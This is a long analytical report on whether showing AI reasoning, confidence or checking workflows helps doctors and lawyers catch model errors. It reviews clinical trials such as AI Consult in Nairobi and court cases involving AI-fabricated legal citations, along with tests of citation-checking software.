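Two-sided explanations are meant to help with these harder cases. The model argues both for and against its answer, so the reader doesn't see a fluent case for only one side. In the experiment on exam problems, people accepted a smaller share of wrong answers with this format than with any other tested. The format also requires no access to the model's internals. Strong, Men and Noble's proposal for deferred medical cases uses the same idea, giving the main reason on each side.

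But the model will also write a fluent case against its right answers. People who saw both sides accepted 67.7% of right answers, compared with 75% for those who saw full traces. If those rates held for a model that is right 90% of the time, then for every 100 answers, people who saw both sides would accept about 0.7 fewer wrong ones but reject about 6.6 more right ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is more than nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one. A hospital might decide that it is for chemotherapy doses but not for routine blood tests.

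The format would also work better if the case against an answer were stronger when the answer was wrong. That may have been true in Palod and colleagues' experiment, where people who saw both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. Each group had 25 people, so the results justify running a larger experiment but not buying the product.

### What a better trial would have to show

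None of these experiments tested working professionals with a current reasoning model on their own kind of work. The most recent leading model in any of them was GPT-5, from August 2025, and the medical studies that name their language model used GPT-4V or GPT-4o. Newer models make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to see, so displayed reasoning could be either more or less useful with newer models than with older ones.

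A convincing trial would keep the model and its answers the same and change only what professionals see: the answer alone, a summary, a short checkable argument, or arguments on both sides. A control group would work without the model, to show how many of the mistakes professionals would have made anyway. The errors should be ones the model actually made, including omissions and faulty judgements, because planted miscalculations are unusually easy to find. Participants should have their normal sources and a realistic amount of time.

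A trial of whether showing the reasoning helps people catch errors should mainly measure how often professionals accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones. Trust, satisfaction and average accuracy can all improve while people catch no more errors. The trial should also record time, since helping people find the same errors in half the time is valuable too.

This would take a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of wrong answers people accept, each group has to judge about 390 wrong answers. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, each group has to review nearly 8,000 answers in total. That would take about 160 professionals per group reviewing 50 answers each, and more to allow for differences between people. Researchers could save money by including more errors, but people notice errors more readily when they are common, so the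 result would probably be too optimistic.

A trial could also test whether any form of displayed reasoning helps professionals tell right answers from wrong ones well enough to do better than an accurate model alone. If the model is right 95% of the time, a doctor who rejects 2% of its right answers has to reject more than 38% of its wrong ones to improve on its accuracy.

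## Does clinical workflow matter more than what the tool displays?

In most of the experiments on confidence figures and explanations, people judged a model's answer, and only the information shown beside it varied. People who think workflow matters more want to change that arrangement, for example by having a doctor commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's, or by having the model check the doctor's plan instead of proposing one.

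The argument for having the doctor and the model form separate opinions is that their disagreements reveal errors. Suppose a doctor is right in 75% of cases and a model in 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are wrong in only 2.5% of cases. In another 30%, exactly one is wrong, and the disagreement gives the doctor a reason to look again. This works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated and its reasoning is unreadable. But if the doctor sees the model's answer first and adopts it, there is no disagreement, and the model's errors go unnoticed.

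Having the model check the doctor's plan also limits the harm its mistakes can do. If the model proposes the treatment instead, any mistake the doctor misses can reach the patient, whereas a mistaken objection does harm only if it leads the doctor to give up a good plan. If the model overlooks an error in the doctor's plan, the patient is no worse off than without the check, unless the doctor was less careful because they expected the model to catch mistakes.

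### Access and training

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested the simplest workflow, in which doctors have a chatbot and use it as they like. Half of the 50 physicians could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, and the other half had only the usual resources. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Vendors have since replaced GPT-4, but a weak model doesn't explain why the physicians gained so little from using it.

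Perhaps the clinicians didn't know how to use the tool. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's advice on each. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. About 70% of each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

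Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Half of the cases contained errors, so if scores on the other cases were unaffected, the loss on the cases with errors must have been about 28 points.

That figure overstates the damage from wrong advice, because the comparison group got correct advice on the same cases and no group worked without the model. But the trial shows that the model's errors could still mislead physicians who had 20 hours of training and were free to ignore its advice.

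### Who should judge first?

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues but changed the workflow. They instructed GPT-4 to assess each case and then compare its assessment with the physician's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. Of the 70 physicians, 27 saw the AI's assessment first and 43 gave their own first.

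| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 75% |
| Physicians first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Everett and colleagues credit the design for gains of 7 and 10 points, compared with 2 points in the earlier trial. The trials are only loosely comparable, because about 32% of participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one. A facilitator also showed participants how to paste the whole case into the system, which may explain much of the improvement. The 75% figure comes from the first answers of physicians who answered before the system did, so some of their later gain could come from taking a second look.

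Overall scores differed by only 3 points between physicians who saw the AI's view first and those who gave their own first. That gap could be chance, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This result counts against the view that doctors should always commit to an opinion first.

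A likely explanation is that a physician who goes first is not influenced by the model's suggestions, but the model is influenced by the physician's. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician went first, and in 3% when the model did. The model had been instructed to disregard the physician's answers. A deployer could avoid the problem by withholding those answers until the model had given its own.

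The model was also more accurate than the physicians on these cases, so they usually improved by moving towards its answers. If the researchers had planted errors, as Qazi and colleagues did, seeing the AI first might well have been worse. The best order therefore depends on how often the model is right compared with the doctor, which counts against the idea that a good workflow makes the model's properties secondary.

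Even fully separate opinions won't expose every error, because doctors and models tend to find the same cases hard. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An assistant based on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who couldn't see it gave a matching diagnosis 39% of the time. In those cases, comparing the two opinions would have shown no disagreement to prompt a second look.

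Doctors who could see the wrong suggestion matched it 56% of the time, but the 17-point difference could be due to chance. Overall, doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 75% of consultations with the assistant, up from 62% without it. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the doctors without the assistant had no reference materials, so the gain would probably be smaller in an ordinary clinic. At least one author lists an affiliation with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

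### From answering to checking

The best-studied checking tool is AI Consult, which Penda Health uses in its Nairobi clinics. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, see most of the patients there. The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback when the clinician clicked a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often didn't act on sound advice.

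Clinicians didn't reliably reject bad advice either. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). Of these, 67 appeared in the clinician's final notes, so the clinicians' review stopped fewer than half, even though clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all encounters. The tool also helped them remove a risk from their original notes in 118 encounters, so it probably did more good than harm.

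Penda redesigned the tool in January 2025 to run in the background. Whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o reviews everything entered so far and returns one of three signals:

- Green means that it found no concerns, and shows a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, and shows a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient, and opens a message that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

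Korom and colleagues describe how much depended on small choices about when and how the tool gave advice. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it embarrassing to reverse. Early versions also gave red alerts for every gap in the patient's history, which would have led to alert fatigue, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It also chose a fast model over one that reasons at length, because advice that arrives after the decision is useless. A hospital that wants a reasoning model to check its doctors' work has to solve the same problems of timing, alert thresholds and speed.

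The 2025 study compared clinicians with and without the new version over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians read a sample of the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The published figures imply that clinicians made diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 48% and 55%. Clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool, as the share of visits in which their first entries set off a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. But staff of Penda and OpenAI, which makes the model, ran the study. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

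A tool that runs automatically also doesn't depend on the clinician's enthusiasm. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) tested a different system, SHAKED, in a hospital emergency department. It was safe to introduce, but according to *Nature Medicine*'s summary of the pilot, use declined steadily over four weeks. A hospital that judges a tool by its first week may therefore greatly overestimate its value. In Nairobi, the benefit of AI Consult grew once Penda started encouraging clinicians to use it.

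Low use can also be mistaken for good judgement. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared specialists' notes on patients who had and hadn't spoken to a chatbot before the visit, and found the two sets almost indistinguishable. It presents this as compelling evidence that the doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments, but the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

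### A randomised trial with patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested AI Consult in a randomised trial from April to July 2025. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Six family physicians judged the cases without knowing whether the clinician had been assigned the tool.

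In 2,000 records, clinicians with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, although the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher. The groups were spread unevenly across clinics (one clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other), so the adjusted figure is probably the better guide. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have prevented many failures or none.

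The trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. Agweyu and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. If the tool cut failures by 16%, in line with the fall in diagnostic errors in the earlier study, the trial would have needed more than 80,000 patients under the same assumptions. Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer still. Only 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were admitted, far too few to show that the tool is safe or that it saves lives.

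The red alerts show more about how clinicians used the tool. The panel reviewed 1,000 of them and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians had to acknowledge each alert, but they followed all of the advice in only 19.5% of cases, part of it in 57.3%, and none of it in 23.2%.

The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians departed from the advice, wholly or in part, in 805 cases. If the panel was right, at least 521 of those departures (65%) were wrong. Under-reliance was evidently a bigger problem here than automation bias. A workflow can make clinicians look at a warning without ensuring that they act on it appropriately.

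### Why better decisions may not show in outcomes

Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. The earlier study suggests that AI Consult prevents about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one treatment error in 50 leads to a treatment failure within two weeks, AI Consult would prevent only one or two of about 20 failures per 1,000 visits. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, makes the same point about illnesses that clear up on their own in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Two weeks is also too short to show the benefit of treating high blood pressure, which may prevent a stroke ten years later.

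Another explanation is that the decisions improved less than the ratings suggest. Experts usually rate decisions from the clinician's notes, and language models are very good at improving notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless et al., 2026) tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers saw 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient and rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. Patients also had laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

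After receiving the model's feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they reported that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of encounters. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions reduced that share by only about one percentage point, which could be chance. The revised plans added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and one test of each kind was positive. They also dropped 31 malaria tests, one of which would have been positive.

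Three academic physicians reviewed the notes on 59 of the patients without meeting them. By their ratings, the feedback reduced the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points. By the ratings of the physicians who had examined the same patients, the share fell by 4 points, which could be chance. Much of the disagreement seems to involve patients with high blood pressure, for whom the model's feedback encouraged treatment. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians at the clinic may have known that a particular patient wouldn't keep taking the tablets. Ratings based on notes, including the panel's verdict on the red alerts in Nairobi, could therefore be too favorable to the AI.

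Abaluck and colleagues also measured how well the health workers filtered the advice. The model made an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have taken it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. The health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought the plan closer and 34% of those that would have taken it further away, so they hardly distinguished between the two. By a simple count, following every recommendation would have brought the plans closer to the physicians' than the health workers' selection did. That count gives trivial and vital suggestions equal weight, and it relies on GPT-5 to classify the recommendations.

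Having the human go first did not solve this. The model could only review the health worker's notes, which left out any symptom nobody had asked about. When the researchers gave the model the physician's observations instead, its advice on laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that led away from the physician's plan. The health workers weren't treating the patients themselves, so they may have taken less care over the advice than they would in practice.

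### Does workflow matter more?

Workflow clearly matters, if only because a calibrated probability is useless once the doctor has sent the patient to the pharmacy.

But display can matter just as much within a fixed workflow. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic light for each answer, based on ratings by three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial gained about as much by consulting the AI after giving their own answer.

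The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because only one trial planted errors. Other models may also spot planted errors more easily than ChatGPT's own mistakes, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. Still, defenders of confidence figures want a per-case score that helps separate right answers from wrong ones, and here such a score helped without any change in who judged first.

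The checking workflow also depends on such properties. AI Consult's three colours are a rough confidence score, and not flagging a minor concern is a form of abstention. If the model couldn't distinguish dangerous plans from harmless ones, Penda would have had to choose between missing dangers and showing clinicians too many red alerts, and changing the timing would not have helped.

The evidence doesn't show that workflow matters more than what the tool displays, because no trial here varied both. A trial that did could compare AI-first and human-first workflows, each with and without a confidence score. It might find that the score helps a lot when doctors see the AI's answer first and hardly at all when they have already made up their minds. Until someone runs such a trial, a hospital should probably settle its workflow first and then test displays within it, because the workflow determines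 whether anyone sees the display in time to use it.

### When the AI is the better judge

All of these workflows leave the final decision to the doctor. That is easy to defend when the doctor is the better judge, but Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, found that an early reasoning model outperformed doctors on some diagnostic tasks. They gave OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians the same records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department, at three stages of each visit. Two other physicians rated the lists of diagnoses and could almost never tell which came from an AI. The table shows how often the model and the physicians listed the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

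| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

In another experiment, a preview version of o1 had a median score of 89% on five cases about managing patients' care. Physicians in an earlier study had scored 34% with their usual resources and 41% with GPT-4. Models have improved a great deal since o1, so the gap may now be wider.

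If the model is right more often than the doctor, every override might seem likely to do harm. But that doesn't follow, because the doctor may be right in some of the cases where the model is wrong. Suppose that 100 patients arrive at triage and the two are right about as often as o1 and the first physician were:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 45 | 10 |
| Doctor wrong | 22 | 23 |

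The model alone gets 67 right and the doctor alone gets 55. When only one of them is right, a doctor who always chose the right answer would get 77 overall, while one who tossed a coin would get 61, which is worse than leaving the decision to the model. To improve on the model, the doctor has to be more than 2.2 times as likely in these cases to insist on their own answer when it is right as when it is wrong. The health workers in Kano fell far short of that in telling helpful advice from unhelpful advice.

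The number of patients whom only the doctor gets right is invented here, and it matters a great deal. If it were zero, the doctor could at best match the model. Brodeur and colleagues' study doesn't measure how well doctors would override o1, because the physicians never saw its answers.

The experiment also understates what a doctor at the bedside can contribute, because both the physicians and o1 worked only from text. Neither could see that a patient looked grey or hear how hard the patient was breathing. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and point out that emergency doctors often have to decide where a patient should go and what to do immediately, rather than name the disease. On a different set of cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses that would be most dangerous to miss.

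Doctors therefore have the strongest grounds for overriding the model when they have information it didn't. A doctor who can see that the patient is confused has a good reason to reject a diagnosis based on a record that describes the patient as alert. A doctor who has the same facts as the model but weighs them differently has a weaker reason, if the model has been more accurate on similar cases. A hospital could ask doctors who override the model to record which kind of reason they have. If a fact was missing, the doctor can add it and run the model again. For a difference of judgement where the stakes are high, a second doctor could assess the case without seeing either answer. None of the trials described here tested such a rule, and it would take up time that an emergency department may not have.

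## How well lawyers and courts catch AI errors

A lawyer can look up a cited case in minutes, whereas a doctor often can't tell at the bedside whether a model's diagnosis is right. If the lawyer doesn't look it up, the opposing lawyer and the judge both have reason to. The argument that models are safer to rely on when users can detect their errors should therefore be strongest in law. Yet invented cases still reach judges, and so do subtler errors that take longer to find.

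### Why easy checks don't happen

The problem drew wide attention in 2023 with *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge found bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty. Searching a legal database would have exposed the error at once, but ChatGPT couldn't independently check its own output.

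More recent errors are often harder to spot. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a ruling by the federal Fifth Circuit appeals court, Elrod (2026) observes that the errors now often consist of false quotations or false statements of law attributed to real cases. The brief in that appeal contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations. For example, it said that one decision had reversed a sanction, when the decision had affirmed it. The court concluded that the lawyer hadn't checked the brief, and fined her $2,500. It would probably have been more lenient if she had been candid about using AI.

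In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), the errors came from a specialist tool, Westlaw's CoCounsel. A court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload case documents to CoCounsel, then spent six hours working on the draft it produced. The three authorities that the court singled out were real, but the quotations from them were false. The brief also claimed that, in an earlier case, the court had reversed a sentencing enhancement that it had actually upheld. The court's first clue was the brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". The court refused to pay the lawyer, removed him from the case and ordered new briefs, which delayed his client's appeal.

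Six hours would have been enough to open three authorities, so lack of time doesn't fully explain the failure. The lawyer seems to have edited the draft without comparing it with its sources. Someone can edit a brief carefully without learning whether its quotations are real.

Lawyers also assume that someone else has checked. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who blamed a paralegal's review for false citations in his brief. The lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks around invented statements of law but kept the statements. That made the errors harder to detect, because a reader can find a false quotation with a text search but has to read the case to find a false paraphrase.

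Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that this lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and that more than 200 of the firm's employees had completed AI ethics training. The court fined him $2,500 and spared the firm. As with the physicians who had 20 hours of AI training, knowing about the risk wasn't enough. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in another Delaware case, the local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute.

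A run of accurate citations also discourages checking. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* gives the example of a brief with 19 citations, of which only the 14th is fake.

### What Charlotin's database can't show

Damien Charlotin's database lists court decisions that deal with AI-fabricated material. It held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal-data company. The total was 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so it tripled in less than ten months. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. By Vaquill's count, cases involving American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

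The database includes only errors that someone noticed and a court then discussed, plus a few cases where AI use remained unconfirmed. It therefore doesn't measure how often AI makes legal errors, or what share of them courts catch. The rise in entries could come from more AI use, more suspicious judges or more thorough collection. The database also can't be used to rank tools, because about 80% of the entries for American lawyers don't identify the tool.

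Clio, which sells legal AI, divides an earlier U.S. count of 955 documented errors by the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023 and gets one error per 41,000 cases. It acknowledges that the calculation omits uncaught errors and includes cases in which nobody used AI. A deployer can therefore learn little from this rate about the risk of error in an AI-assisted brief.

The database is also likely to overrepresent errors that are easy to prove. Judges have an obvious reason to ask about AI when they can't find a cited case, but usually not when an argument is weak or omits a relevant precedent they never learn about. Invented cases may dominate the public record even if other errors do more damage.

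### From invented cases to bad arguments

Legal errors differ greatly in how much work it takes to find them.

| Error | What the lawyer must do | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Look up the citation and compare the case name | Run the lookup, if its database is complete |
| False quotation | Open the case and search for the words | Match the text, if it has the full opinion |
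| Real case that doesn't support the claim | Read the relevant part of the opinion | Flag likely mismatches, with some mistakes |
| Overruled law | Check how later courts and legislatures treated it | Flag many examples, with an up-to-date record of later decisions |
| Omitted adverse authority | Search again without relying on the model's answer | Suggest missing cases, but not prove that none remain |
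| Wrong argument from right sources | Work through the argument and its alternatives | Raise objections for the lawyer to judge |

Even the easiest check, confirming that a citation exists, needs care. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a citation with a real volume and page number but the wrong case name. Software that checked only the volume and page number would miss the error.

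Links from claims to sources help lawyers find false quotations and unsupported claims faster, but lawyers still have to read the sources. If looking up a case takes two minutes and reading the relevant part takes 20, a lawyer checking a brief that cites 40 cases needs 80 minutes to confirm that they exist and more than 13 hours to confirm that they support the brief. A lawyer who only looks up the cases can therefore honestly report having checked every citation and still miss the errors that matter most.

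Overruled law can pass all of these checks. In a Stanford test of legal research tools, one tool gave the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The case behind that standard is real and supported the claim when the Court decided it. A lawyer with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each case, can often find this kind of error faster than an unsupported claim. The error may be much harder to find without one. Liu and colleagues note that CourtListener, a large free database, doesn't record whether a precedent is still good law.

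Opposing lawyers, who have no equivalent in medicine, help catch omitted authority because they have good reason to cite the cases that a brief left out. But they have no reason to point out an argument that hurts only the client it was written for. Suppose a model drafts an accurate, well-sourced argument that a client ended a contract properly, but the argument concedes that the contract was binding. If the client's best defence was that no contract existed, the other side will accept the concession. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, includes arguments that subtly hurt the client among AI's legal mistakes. Court records are unlikely to show how common such arguments are.

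### Tests of legal research tools

Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) describes the best-known test of specialist tools. The researchers put more than 200 open-ended questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search a database of legal documents before they generate an answer. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than 17% of questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on more than 34%. (The published version of the study puts the top rate at 33%.)

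The researchers defined hallucination broadly, counting any answer that described the law or facts incorrectly or was misgrounded, meaning that it stated the law correctly but cited a source that didn't support it. Vendors had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. The Stanford results are compatible with that promise if it means only that the cited cases exist, but then it doesn't cover most of the errors in the table above.

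These rates are now history, and they were never estimates for routine work. The researchers chose challenging questions, including some with false premises, and the vendors have changed their products since 2024. Newer tests give a mixed picture:

- Vals AI tested tools in July 2025. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* reports accuracy of 78% to 81% for specialist tools, 80% for ChatGPT with web search and 69% for lawyers.
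- Liu and colleagues had eight successive free-tier ChatGPT models draft legal documents. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model and 6.57% for GPT-5.1.
- *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law in November 2026. The best almost never invented a section of a statute, even from memory. GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9% of the sections it cited, and a version with extra legal training invented 11.1%.

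The best current models may therefore almost never invent authorities, at least for statutes, but a lawyer can't assume this of every model or every product marketed for legal work. Small error rates also add up over a whole brief. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation at GPT-4o's rate and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's.

In a 2025 randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues that included human review, 127 law students completed legal tasks with a reasoning model (OpenAI's o1-preview), a retrieval tool (Vincent AI) or no AI. According to LLRX, both tools greatly increased productivity. The reasoning model improved the students' legal analysis but introduced hallucinations into their work, while students with the retrieval tool produced hallucinations at about the same rate as those without AI.

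The result suggests that better reasoning doesn't make up for a lack of sources. The students' own review also didn't remove all of the reasoning model's invented material. But o1-preview dates from 2024, and deployers can now buy tools that combine reasoning with retrieval. Practising lawyers might also have checked more carefully than students whose work would never reach a judge, although the sanctions cases give reason to doubt this.

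### Software that checks citations

Software might check citations when lawyers don't. Liu and colleagues at Princeton built LePhantomCite to test how well it can do this. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them: invented cases, mismatched names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated holdings. They added 300 statements that older language models had written about cases, most of them wrong.

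They then ran AI agents that could search legal databases and the web. The table shows how many of the errors each system found and how many of its warnings were right.

| | Errors found | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 agent with search | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

The GPT-5 agent found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Liu and colleagues conclude that misstated holdings are the hardest errors to detect, which doesn't match these figures. They say the agent did poorly on page numbers because many cases' official page numbers are available only through Westlaw and LexisNexis. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's earlier summary, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, reports that the agent found every invented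 case and 97.1% of mismatched names.

Software is therefore good at the checks that take a lawyer two minutes and useful for some that take 20. But false warnings are a bigger problem than the table suggests, because about a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error. Suppose that a real brief has 100 citations and five are wrong. If each system gave false warnings at the same rate per correct citation as in the test, the results would be roughly:

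| | Errors found, out of 5 | False warnings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agent with search | 4 | 38 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 3 | 6 |

A lawyer who gets 38 false warnings per brief may start dismissing them, as clinicians do with drug alerts. Claude Code gives about nine warnings, which are much easier to act on, but it misses two of the five errors. Some false warnings come from gaps in the free databases. Of 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find, the GPT-5 agent flagged 25% and a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent flagged 65.9%.

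The GPT-5 results come from a model that is now a few generations old, and planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make. The GPT-5 agent also found more than ten typos in the original, human-written briefs. They were trivial, such as a wrong digit in a volume number, but they show that careful lawyers missed citation errors before AI began drafting briefs.

### What the rules require

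The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) sets out lawyers' duties when they use generative AI (GAI). As Vaquill quotes it, managers must set clear policies on permitted use, and the amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". A lawyer could therefore check a rough internal summary less thoroughly than a brief.

Courts are stricter about what lawyers file. The Sixth Circuit told lawyers to check that every citation is accurate, and warned that the risks remain even when the tool comes from a trusted legal vendor. Under Delaware's Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe existing law supports it. Will held that the lawyer can't delegate this duty to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program.

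Judges disagree about whether AI needs its own rules. The Fifth Circuit considered making lawyers certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but decided that existing rules were sufficient. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a recent change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately. One judge's standing order, which Spill quotes, bans AI for research except for tools built into services such as Westlaw and Lexis, and requires a lawyer or paralegal to check each citation. A lawyer signed the required certification but still filed a brief with invented cases.

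A lawyer's signature on a filing is weak evidence that someone has opened the sources. In *Farris*, the court ordered the lawyer to supply a copy of every authority from Westlaw or LexisNexis, but only after it had found the errors. A firm could require the same copies before filing and have the lawyer mark the passage that supports each claim. That would at least make someone open each case, though no experiment has tested whether it reduces errors.

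Courts also expect each side to check the other's filings for AI errors. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes cases in which the side that filed false citations had to pay the other side's legal fees, including for finding those citations. But in a 2025 California case, the court refused to award fees to an opponent who hadn't noticed the errors, according to Clio. Checking by opponents is a weaker safeguard if both sides rely on AI. *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario* (Amir, 2026) reports that a judge removed lawyers after finding that both sides had used it.

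### Would a probability or an abstention help?

Courts require lawyers to look up every case they cite in a filing, so a model's estimate that a case is 98% likely to exist is of little use to them. Demir's threshold for skipping a check therefore doesn't apply to court filings.

Probabilities could still help lawyers decide which cases to read most closely. A lawyer with time to study only eight of the 40 cases in a brief would find about 39% of the unsupported claims by using confidence scores as informative as the best probe in Khanmohammadi and colleagues' comparison, compared with 20% by choosing at random. The lawyer would still miss most of the errors. Confidence may be less informative than that in legal work. LLRX cites a study of models from 2023 that found no relationship between expressed confidence and accuracy on legal questions.

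Abstention is more useful, because a citation the model withholds can't end up in a brief. It would most help people who represent themselves, since they rarely have access to Westlaw and may not know that AI can invent cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that weak models should abstain from legal work or hand it to a stronger model. But a lawyer may read "I found no authority" as evidence that none exists, just as clinicians seem to have treated a diagnosis as less likely when an AI didn't mention it, so the model should also list where it searched.

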